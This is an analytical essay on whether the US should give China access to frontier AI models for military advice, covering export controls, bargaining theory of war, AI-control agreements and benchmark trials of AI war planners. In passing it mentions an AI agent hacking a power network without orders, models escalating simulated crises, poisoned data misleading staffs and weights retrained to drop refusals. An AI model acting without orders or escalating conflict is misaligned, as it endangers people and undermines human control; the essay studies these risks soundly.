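Vidyanand Choudhary, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, raises a narrower objection in *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (The Blaze, 2026). He accepts that Washington should deny China dangerous capabilities, but wants it to leave other customers alone. He thinks licensing makes most sense when a transaction hands over a lasting capability, such as a model's weights, and least when a customer uses a service that the provider monitors. He argues that companies unsure whom they may legally serve will turn away harmless foreign customers, who may then go to Chinese suppliers.

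Glueck mainly objects to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to rented compute. The version the House passed would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use by any "foreign person", including a Canadian or Japanese company, if the department saw a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Glueck attacks the Senate version, which he says would bar all cloud services to Chinese-owned companies abroad and to any customer that employs a Chinese national. Senator McCormick's office (2025) describes a narrower bill that covers access to controlled items by persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The burden on allies therefore depends heavily on the final wording.

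In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) adds that lost customers may not come back. More users give a developer more feedback, and other companies build software around its model. Glueck's example is Huawei's 5G equipment, which spread through low prices and state finance and was then very expensive for countries to replace. But China may weaken its own appeal, since Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to its best models.

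The 18-day June shutdown tested customers' trust in American suppliers. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that it revealed a government "kill switch" and helped Chinese developers. Fortune (2026) reports that potential customers, especially in Europe, now see a need for fallback options, and that the most capable open models are Chinese. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders.

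However, the shutdown can't explain most of China's gains. Z.ai must have trained its model well before the order, even if it chose its slogan afterwards. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Much of that growth probably came before June. In April, Chan had already attributed the models' popularity to their low cost and the freedom to adapt them. Customers moving their contracts after the shutdown would be better evidence of lost trust.

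### The sellers' interest

Nvidia would earn billions of dollars from sales to China, and Oracle would lose customers under the Remote Access Security Act. Glueck claims the Senate bill would close 30 to 45 per cent of the world market to American providers, which shows how much his industry thinks it has at stake. TechNet also represents technology companies, so their figures all need independent checking, as Anthropic's do.

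Chan, Choudhary and Jamison work at universities or think tanks, and they share some of the companies' concerns about broad controls. But all three would deny advanced capabilities to China's armed forces, and none calls for selling China the best American chips. They most strongly support keeping allies and ordinary foreign customers supplied, which Washington could do without selling more to China.

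## The case that the model matters less than judgement and data

The cases for denying China access and for selling to it both assume that a better model makes an army noticeably better. Some scholars and military planners doubt that. They argue that AI helps an army make good decisions only if the army has reliable information to give the model and knows what it wants, and war makes both difficult. If they are right, a PLA staff with the best American model might plan only a little better than it does today.

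### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, who studies international relations, made the best-known version of this argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that by making statistical prediction easier, AI raises the value of the good data and clear judgement people need alongside it, both of which may be missing in war.

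In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from the information available, which includes recognising a ship in a photograph as well as forecasting. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. They argue that better prediction makes data and judgement more valuable, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper.

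In the island example, once the neighbour has moved its patrols, the convoy has a 60 per cent chance of delivering the supplies and the night runs have about a 30 per cent chance. Even if a model could supply both figures reliably, the choice would still depend on how bad it would be to lose the convoy. If we ignore the loss of a few small boats, the convoy is 30 percentage points more likely to succeed but carries a 40 per cent risk of being lost. It is the better choice only if losing it would be less than three-quarters as bad as delivering the supplies would be good. More data about patrols can't settle that, because it depends on how much risk of war the government will accept.

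Applied to the question of access, the argument runs as follows:

1. A military decision needs data, prediction, judgement and action.
2. AI makes prediction cheap, but it doesn't supply missing data or decide what an army should want.
3. When one ingredient becomes cheap, the result depends mostly on those that are still scarce.
4. War makes good data and clear judgement scarce, and the enemy tries to make them scarcer.

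On this argument, a stronger model changes little by itself. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote about armies in general, but Lindsay later came close to applying the argument to China. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), he calls the "input theory" of military AI "plausible but incomplete". The theory equates better data, computing power and algorithms with more military power, and people who hold it easily conclude that China will gain a major advantage unless someone controls its inputs.

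Good data and judgement make a model more useful, so an army with good sensors and an experienced staff could gain a great deal from a stronger one. The argument therefore implies that access helps such armies most, and doesn't show that access is harmless.

The benefit also depends on the task. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over much of logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and aims are settled. In targeting, the aim may be clear but the data poor, and a machine may then fire on civilians or friendly troops. Intelligence and planning usually involve plenty of data but hard judgements, so people and machines have to work together. In strategy and command, where data are poor and judgements hardest, people keep the advantage. A model should therefore help more with planning a convoy than with deciding whether to hold an island.

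### From board games to war

*We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (Hunter and Bowen, 2023) goes further, arguing that command decisions need abductive logic but machine learning relies on inductive logic, and that more data or computing power won't overcome the difference. Induction draws a general rule from many cases, while abduction looks for the explanation that best accounts for a few facts.

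Suppose a neighbouring country's missile boats leave harbour on a Tuesday night. They have done so on 50 earlier Tuesdays, always for an exercise, so induction suggests another exercise. But an officer who also knows that the country has cancelled all leave for its navy and sent out a hospital ship would look for an explanation that covers all three facts, and might conclude that an attack is coming.

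If Hunter and Bowen are right, even a much stronger model would be of limited use to a commander, and keeping it from the PLA would protect little. But we can't infer what a system can do from how it learned alone. Language models can propose explanations for an odd set of facts when asked, though only tests can show whether those explanations are good enough for a commander.

AI's victories in games are weak evidence that it would make a good general. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. StarCraft, a video game about building and commanding armies, hides much of the map and so resembles war more closely. But in all three games the rules stay fixed, winning is exactly defined, and the program can practise against itself millions of times, whereas a military staff can fight the battle for the island only once.

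Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) compares war with eight conditions that favour machine learning, taken from Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of examples, clear feedback, and a task that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay finds that war complicates all eight, although tolerance for error is easier to meet because commanders accept some mistakes. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so past wars make poor training data. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, the task will also change faster and become harder to learn.

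An army can train a program in a simulation, but the program then learns to beat the simulated enemy rather than the real one. Lindsay recalls a warning from the 1980s by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that the programmers had to make assumptions about enemy weapons, that the enemy could change those weapons on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software realistically beforehand. Similarly, a program trained against simulated patrol boats might be no use if the enemy laid mines.

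This objection is stronger against game-playing programs than against language models, which learn from histories, manuals and news as well as any exercises. A language model could suggest mines, or a truce to let food through, even if neither had appeared in a simulation. But it lacks the feedback that a game-playing program gets after every match.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, accepts that the algorithms behind game-playing AI wouldn't transfer to combat but argues that superhuman speed, precision and coordination could be extremely valuable there. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* says that when a person and a computer play chess as a team with 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person contributes nothing. That is a serious point about missile defence, where seconds matter, but it applies less to a staff with ten days to supply an island.

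### Putting a model to work

The organisational version of the argument is that the advantage goes to the force that connects models to its operational data and changes its own way of working. Operational data are the records a force needs to plan and fight, such as the location of its units, the state of its ships, and recent sightings of the enemy. This version includes no claim about the limits of AI.

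In 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reported estimates that open Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months. It called that lead effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told the site that once models are "good enough", the advantage depends on other factors, including how fast a force fields its models, how well it links them to its command systems and operational data, and whether its people will use them in everyday work. A rival that was better at these could quickly cancel out a three-month lead.

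The US armed forces are the best evidence for this view, since American companies make most of the frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said his department has historically under-deployed AI. Estes thinks the department's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a tool that people trust in operations. To close that gap, the Pentagon needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules on who may decide what, and connections to older systems that weren't designed for AI.

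Some of the obstacles are physical. Under OpenAI's Pentagon contract, its models work only through the cloud, so a unit loses them if the enemy cuts its connection. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to build AI that works with poor communications, but the project is at an early stage. The problem is smaller for advisory AI than for AI in a drone, because a headquarters can usually protect its connections better. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that AI is already in use for intelligence and planning, and that the greater challenge is at the tactical level.

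Lindsay compares AI with gunpowder and aircraft, which changed war only after states had rebuilt their doctrine and defence industries around them. Some states failed to do so, and some that succeeded still lost their wars. He also compares AI with electric power in factories. Owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor missed the larger gains, which came from new layouts such as the assembly line.

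An army may also find it hard to tell whether its changes are working. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, points out that an army can easily measure whether it is faster, but not whether it is better. Engineers can check whether software labelled a tank correctly and retrain it if it didn't. But a staff that produces a plan in two hours instead of two days knows it has saved time and may never learn whether it picked the right plan.

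The Cipher Brief also claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow". Beijing may be able to order a company to cooperate that quickly, but by the site's own reasoning PLA officers would still need years to learn to use the product. The general model may matter less than the work around it, but an army can't start that work without a model. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, finds that every current military use it examined relies on a civilian company's model, because armed forces find it too expensive to build their own.

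### Do newer models change the argument?

Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote their essay two years before ChatGPT appeared, and even in 2023 Lindsay called artificial general intelligence science fiction. Today's general models can work for many hours on open-ended tasks, looking for information, writing programs and correcting some of their own errors. The word "prediction" leaves out much of that work, even if each step is technically a prediction of the next word.

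The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike plans, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This shows that AI can do a great deal of planning work in a real war, which fits the prediction that people and machines would share such work. It does not show whether the war's aims were sensible.

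A more direct test comes from US Forces Japan, where planners used language models in their work. Denzel (2026), who was one of them, describes the experience in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*. They worked mostly on classified networks with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and asked models to define the command's roles and missions. The command prepares forces, manages an alliance and carries out policy, and these jobs compete. Each time, the models produced a tidy scheme that favoured one role and played down another.

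The planners could generate such schemes with little effort, so they compared many and looked for where each one failed. They eventually advised the commander to keep three separate roles and stop trying to rank them in a single scheme. Denzel concludes that AI saved a great deal of drafting time and helped show where the commander had to choose, but couldn't make the choice. He also warns that a balanced, well-written plan can hide the fact that nobody has set priorities.

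His account supports the claim that judgement stays scarce. But it is one planner's view, there was no comparison staff working without AI, and stronger models have come out since. The planners also gave the models a problem that was almost entirely about priorities. A stronger model might make much more difference to a convoy plan, where a staff can check the tides, fuel and loading times.

Other writers doubt that people will keep making the judgements themselves. Johnson (2022) expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgement deeper into the system. A list that ranks a radar above a bridge already includes a judgement about which matters more. If tired officers approve the list without reading it, the model has in effect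 made that judgement for them. Reliance on a model could also weaken the judgement that an army needs to use it well, and Defense One (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users' thinking.

Even if both sides in a war had artificial general intelligence, a government would still have to decide what to fight for. One writer in Small Wars Journal argues that in such a war, the side that slowed down for human decisions would lose, which may be true of some battles.

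The strongest objection to this argument is that the model itself may help with integration. Much of that work is writing software, converting old records and joining databases, and Claude already writes most of the code for Anthropic's own systems. An army with a strong model might therefore need fewer skilled engineers and less time to put it to use. But the model couldn't supply data that no sensor recorded, or give officers experience of war.

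The premise that war makes data and judgement scarce holds up well against these replies, because it rests on how enemies act against each other and on disagreements about aims. The assumptions that AI supplies only prediction and that integration depends on people alone are much weaker than they were in 2020. A stronger model can probably change more by itself than Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument implies, especially in operational planning.

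### What a government would guard

If this view is broadly right, a government should guard its operational data and its integration know-how more closely than it guards general models. A rival with records of American exercises could train a model to anticipate American commanders. It could also corrupt the data so that an American model misled American staff. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to poison data in this way, and to attack judgement by spreading disinformation and dividing allies. A civilian model that an army has retrained on secret records would need the same protection as the records, because attackers might reconstruct classified data from its answers, as MP-IDSA warns.

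Integration know-how is harder to protect. It includes software and written procedures, but much of it is in the heads of engineers, contractors and officers who have made such systems work. Limits on whom they may advise or work for would probably protect it better than limits on chips.

Such a policy would do more to protect American strengths than to hold back Chinese ones. Washington can't stop the PLA from recording its own exercises, watching American ships or learning by practice. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay asked whether the PLA had the technical skill, flexibility and experience to make AI work in wartime. If the PLA lacks these now but acquires them later, a strong model will become more useful to it.

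## The case for agreed restraint

Supporters of agreed restraint worry less about how a model would help China's army than about how two governments behave when neither can tell how good the other's AI is, or when one expects the other to pull ahead. They think denying China access unilaterally can make war more likely by worsening both problems, a view that draws on a theory of war much older than language models. They think the rivals should agree to limit the most dangerous uses together.

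### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen even though they destroy things that both sides value. Two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree on it without fighting. He imagines two players dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50 per cent chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and states A and B would lose c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> by fighting, measured as shares of the prize, both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub> to fighting.

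Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still miss such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or determination, and a motive to lie about it. Or they may see a good bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it. The theory leaves out panic, vanity and leaders who profit from wars that other people fight, but it shows which wars could happen even if every government had excellent advice.

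### A hidden advantage in planning

Suppose two states dispute waters worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. State B thinks the odds are even, so it expects 30 from a war and will refuse any offer below that. State A believes its model's plans raise its chance of winning to 95 per cent, so it expects 75. No division of 100 can give one side 75 and the other 30. If A believed the model had raised its chance only to 75 per cent, it would expect 55 and the two could still agree. Disagreement rules out a deal only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 per cent plus the combined cost of war, which is 140 per cent here.

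A could tell B about the model, but B would have little reason to believe it. To prove the claim, A would have to show its plans, and B would then move its patrols. A navy can display a missile boat and still use it afterwards, but a plan loses much of its value once the enemy has read it. Fearon gives a similar reason why states rarely publish their war plans.

His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan's advantage came partly from intelligence about Russian forces in the region, which had helped it prepare an effective offensive. It also knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced any of this, so they refused to compromise and Japan attacked.

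AI could widen such disagreements. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay applying Fearon's theory to AI, points out that satellites can help outsiders estimate a data centre's capacity but cannot show which algorithms run inside it. Denying China access adds to the uncertainty, because Chinese planners who can't use an American model have to guess what it can do. Access would only partly help, because the planners still wouldn't see how the US armed forces had adapted the model or what secret data they had given it.

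According to the theory, two nuclear powers won't want to fight over territory if both expect a war to do them more harm than the territory is worth, even if each expects to win. The risk of war is greater when they expect it to stay small, or when one side seizes something believing the other won't resist.

### Acting before the balance shifts

A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later, even if neither side is hiding anything. Suppose the disputed waters yield gas worth 10 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side 20 and settle ownership for good. B has an even chance of winning today, so war now is worth 30 to it. But A is about to get a much better military adviser, which would cut B's chance to 5 per cent from next year.

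A could offer B 4 a year for ten years. B would receive 40 and A would keep 60, and both would prefer that to fighting. After the first year, however, the balance will have shifted and B could no longer gain anything by going to war, so A could stop the transfers. If B expects this, it can count on at most the first year's 10, which is less than the 30 it would get by attacking now. B therefore attacks unless A can immediately hand over something large that it can't later take back.

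Fearon argues that a shift in power leads to preventive war only if the stronger state also cannot commit itself to future restraint. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would make this commitment problem unusually severe. The state that built it first might become so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking a treaty. The essay puts the chance of such an advantage above 50 per cent for a country that develops superintelligence alone, but offers no calculation.

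Chinese leaders could read American arguments for denial as a forecast of this shift. A leader who believed Amodei's comparison with mice and humans might think it safer to act before the American lead grew, by sabotaging American data centres or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

The argument applies only if the shift in power is large, fast and foreseen. The present gap of about half a year has not produced such a shift, and if armies take years to absorb AI, a state that is falling behind has time to bargain. The theory supports slow and predictable change, whichever country gains, so it does not support unlimited access either. If sales let China overtake the United States quickly, Washington would be the one with a reason to act early.

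### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that restraint rest on the threat of sabotage rather than on trust. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks on its training runs or, in the extreme case, physical attacks on its data centres. Knowing this, each major power would hold back. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

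The proposal combines this deterrence with non-proliferation. Governments would guard model weights against theft and track advanced chips, above all to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other hostile groups. Washington and Beijing could share that aim even while each threatened the other's largest AI projects. The proposal also calls for the United States to keep competing, for example by making more of its own chips, so it doesn't require the country to give up its lead.

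The plan's threat of sabotage deters only if each state can see how close its rival is to superintelligence, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary project for one and attack it. The plan is meant to solve the problem of broken promises, but it runs into Fearon's problem of private information. Supporters can reply that nuclear deterrence has also worked without perfect knowledge, but a nuclear attack is much easier to recognise than an AI breakthrough.

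Threatening sabotage would also do little to stop armies from using the AI advisers they already have, though it might restrain the development of much stronger ones. Training a frontier model occupies a very large data centre for weeks or months, which gives a saboteur a target. A finished model needs far fewer machines, and an army can keep copies at several headquarters.

### Could better advice prevent wars?

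Good advice to both governments might make war less likely. Fearon accepts that analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions because war is complicated. He excludes this from his theory only because he assumes fully rational states. Real governments make such mistakes. If each had an adviser that reasoned well from the same public evidence, their estimates might move closer together and leave more room for a deal.

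The crisis of July 1914 shows how much an adviser might have helped. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering" from Russia. As Fearon points out, Russia had reason to sound determined whether or not it meant to fight, so even an excellent adviser couldn't have relied on its words. But the German chancellor also avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, partly because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor. An adviser could have warned him that it was dangerous not to ask.

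Better reasoning can correct a bad estimate or raise a question that a government failed to ask, but it can't reveal the other side's secrets or make a promise binding. It might even help a government bluff. In the gas example, a perfectly rational adviser to state B would recommend the attack. The case for giving both governments good advice therefore depends on how many wars result from poor reasoning and on whether models reason well under pressure. The second is uncertain because some models have escalated simulated crises.

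Speed creates a separate danger. In *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the PLA has sought AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He said that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects repeated fatal mistakes. But he said there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, which leaves negotiators unsure what to prohibit.

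### What the nuclear locks suggest

During the Cold War, American officials faced a similar question about whether to share technology with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a weapon from working unless someone enters the right code. Some people wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill Americans. Others feared that sharing a lock's design would expose secrets about the weapon around it, or that safer weapons would encourage Moscow to keep more of them ready. The United States disclosed the idea publicly but kept the designs secret.

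Some knowledge prevents accidents without helping to win battles. A lock, for example, makes a warhead safer but no more powerful. In military AI, the closest equivalents are procedures. The United States could tell China how it ensures that a named officer approves each strike, how it records what a model recommended, or how staff can challenge the recommendation. It could do this without handing over a model or helping the PLA plan a blockade.

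Testing methods that make military AI safer can also make it more useful in war. A method that detects when a model invents enemy positions, for example, makes accidents less likely but also helps an army build a better planner. Governments could share examples of dangerous failures more freely than the techniques for fixing them, though a rival might use even a list of failures to decide where to attack.

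The recipient must also trust what it receives. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but did not hand over the locks, and Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch. Beijing would have the same worry about American safety software. It could more easily accept a written method and build its own software from it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

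In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered a narrow but important decision. It did not provide for inspections or stop either side from using AI to interpret warnings or draft options for the person deciding.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the arrangement would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident (quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, which is close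 to sharing the idea of a safeguard without its design.

The channel addresses the danger that an AI agent might break into a power company's network without orders and the victim might mistake this for a deliberate attack. A warning from the other government could help if the victim believed it. But a government that had ordered the attack would have every reason to send the same message, so the channel will need a record of honest reports before its warnings are likely to be believed in a crisis.

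Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent announced a further agreement the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it as meaning that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first description could cover a decision to move a patrol, but the second covers only the launch of a major operation.

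Neither version restricts military-advisory AI much, since people already make the final decision when they use it. An officer counts as involved whether they approve a model's plan after ten seconds or spend a day testing it first. A useful rule would have to specify which decisions need a person and what that person must do before approving them.

The agreement's status is also unclear. VOA found no mention of it in the written statements issued after the talks. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

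Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead. He evidently sees no contradiction in agreeing with China to limit some uses while keeping technology from it. Fearon's theory suggests some tension, because the controls aim to widen the gap between the two countries, and a widening gap makes promises between rivals hard to trust.

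### China's stated position

The Chinese government began calling for restraint in military AI before the latest chip controls. Its 2021 position paper called on countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently, keep weapons under human control and not seek absolute military advantage. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI development. Beijing thus presents American denial of technology as part of the danger that restraint should address. Its foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

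This position suits a country that is behind. A ban on seeking absolute advantage would restrict the leading country more than China, and a rule against technological barriers would help China catch up. The offer may still be sincere, since a weaker power has good reason to want limits. But China's record is mixed. In September 2024 it did not endorse an international blueprint on military AI from Seoul that called for human control over nuclear decisions, though it accepted similar language from Biden two months later.

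### Advice leaves no trace

The main objection to agreed restraint is that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors can count missiles and measure a reactor's fuel, but advice, as supporters of denial point out, is hard to observe. The same servers can run a payroll and compare invasion routes. Even if an army opened its records, it could keep the important ones on another machine. A state that obeyed a ban on AI planning would therefore risk fighting a rival that had ignored it.

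The objection that compliance can't be verified seems decisive against a general ban on AI military advice, but it has less force against rules that each side would want to follow anyway. Neither government wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war with its own missiles, so each has reason to keep a person in charge of them whether or not the other does. A channel for communicating about incidents doesn't need inspectors either. Agreements depend more on verification when they require states to give up larger advantages.

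Negotiators could instead limit things that outsiders can see. Large data centres are visible from space, so the two countries might declare them or agree to give notice before very large training runs. That could slow the development of stronger AI advisers, but it would not show how an army used the models it had. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concedes that more openness might also backfire if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than it had thought.

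The same essay suggests better lie detection, which might show whether leaders intend to keep a treaty, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others. Neither exists in a form a rival could trust. An army with a model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing, and the other side would have no way of knowing whether it had.

Governments can also make a promise more believable by ensuring that breaking it would hurt them. Fearon shows that a statement with no consequences for the government making it may change nothing, because a rival expects to hear it whether or not it is true. Leaders can create consequences by committing themselves in public, where their own citizens or allies would hold a reversal against them. The Shenzhen agreement has created few so far, since one government has described it on television and the other has not described it at all. A joint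 text would be a modest improvement. The presidents will probably have their next chance to produce one at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

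## How good AI military advice is

Each of the four positions on access depends partly on a guess about how much a strong model would help a commander. Supporters of denial expect future models to help a great deal, while sceptics expect much less. Armed forces and researchers have begun testing existing models. The results are fairly good for planning a defined operation, but much worse or unclear for deciding whether to threaten, fight or back down.

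### Trials against human staffs

The closest comparison between AI tools and military planners comes from the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Each experiment covers a single part of managing a battle, according to DefenseScoop, so none tests a whole campaign plan.

In the first round of an Air Force experiment, programmers spent two weeks building AI tools that staff officers then tried in high-pressure scenarios. The Air Force said the tools made the staff's decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, but that figure doesn't measure how good the decisions were.

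The July round was about choosing the best weapon for a target that someone has already identified. The software answered in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people, according to the U.S. Department of War. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander can read 300 options, so a person or program has to shorten the list, and how that is done shapes the decision.

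The September round is the most relevant because the tools had to draft courses of action. Six companies and an Air Force team brought software, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The tasks included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled ship that was drifting. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, Henley reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

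Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the planners' normal training, and one planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of data beforehand. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. The company behind the 97 per cent score had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

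The headline figures also compare the best tool with the average person. If seven tools of equal ability take a short test, the top score will beat their average by luck alone. Henley gives neither the tools' average nor the best human team's score, and doesn't explain how the assessors judged validity. A valid plan may also be a bad one. In the island example, the convoy and the night runs are both valid, but it is hard to know which will still work after the neighbour moves its patrols.

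The trial is still useful, because staffs regularly face problems in war that they haven't trained for. Software that reliably supplies facts such as a missile's range could help inexperienced staffs most. That would fit the suggestion that the PLA has more to gain than other armies, though no published trial has tested this.

The tools also made fewer obvious mistakes than many people expect of AI. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), although The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported some in the Air Force's targeting tests. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Staff can finish such a plan if they have hours to spare, but may have to use it as it is if they have only a minute.

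### Plans marked against a checklist

Language models have been drafting military plans since at least 2024, when the US Army's COA-GPT used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to generate courses of action quickly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine later models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Each model acted as a tactical commander and wrote a course of action, which could earn up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. *WARBENCH* reports the total on a scale from 0 to 1.

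Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, averaging 0.84. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged about 0.7. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored 0.22 or less. Every model did worse in cities and mountains, in irregular wars, and when one side was much stronger than the other.

| Type of scenario | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open or desert ground | 0.94 | 0.85 |
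| Cities | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| War between states | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Hybrid or "grey zone" conflict | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Forces up to 2 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Forces more than 3 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The PLA can download DeepSeek's model whatever the US government decides. On this test, denying China access could therefore have withheld at most the difference between the two columns, which is between 0.07 and 0.16. The scores can't be translated into military outcomes, so a difference of 0.16 might decide a battle or have no effect on it.

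The models did badly when intelligence reports were incomplete or false. When Li and colleagues removed 20 per cent of the sentences describing a situation, Claude's score hardly changed, but it fell to 0.74 at 40 per cent and 0.52 at 60 per cent. False reports did more damage than missing ones. When conflicting reports replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details, Claude scored 0.48. Models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction, or to fall back on comparing troop numbers, instead of asking for more information as a careful officer would.

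This weakness could matter more than the average score because an enemy will plant false reports. Doing so is an easy way for the weaker side to counter a strong AI adviser. The weakness also supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that good data remain scarce in war however good the model is.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the plans complied with the laws of war. Claude complied at 92 per cent of the points where a legal limit applied, DeepSeek at 82 per cent and the small models at 31 to 39 per cent. Most violations happened because the model failed to identify the limit, for instance by missing that a building was a hospital. Having the models reason before answering raised compliance by about four percentage points, but improved the quality of the plans by only 0.02.

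Some models refused to plan for some scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro turned down 18 per cent of them. The three American commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar. Refusals are therefore an unreliable way for a company to keep its model from helping the PLA.

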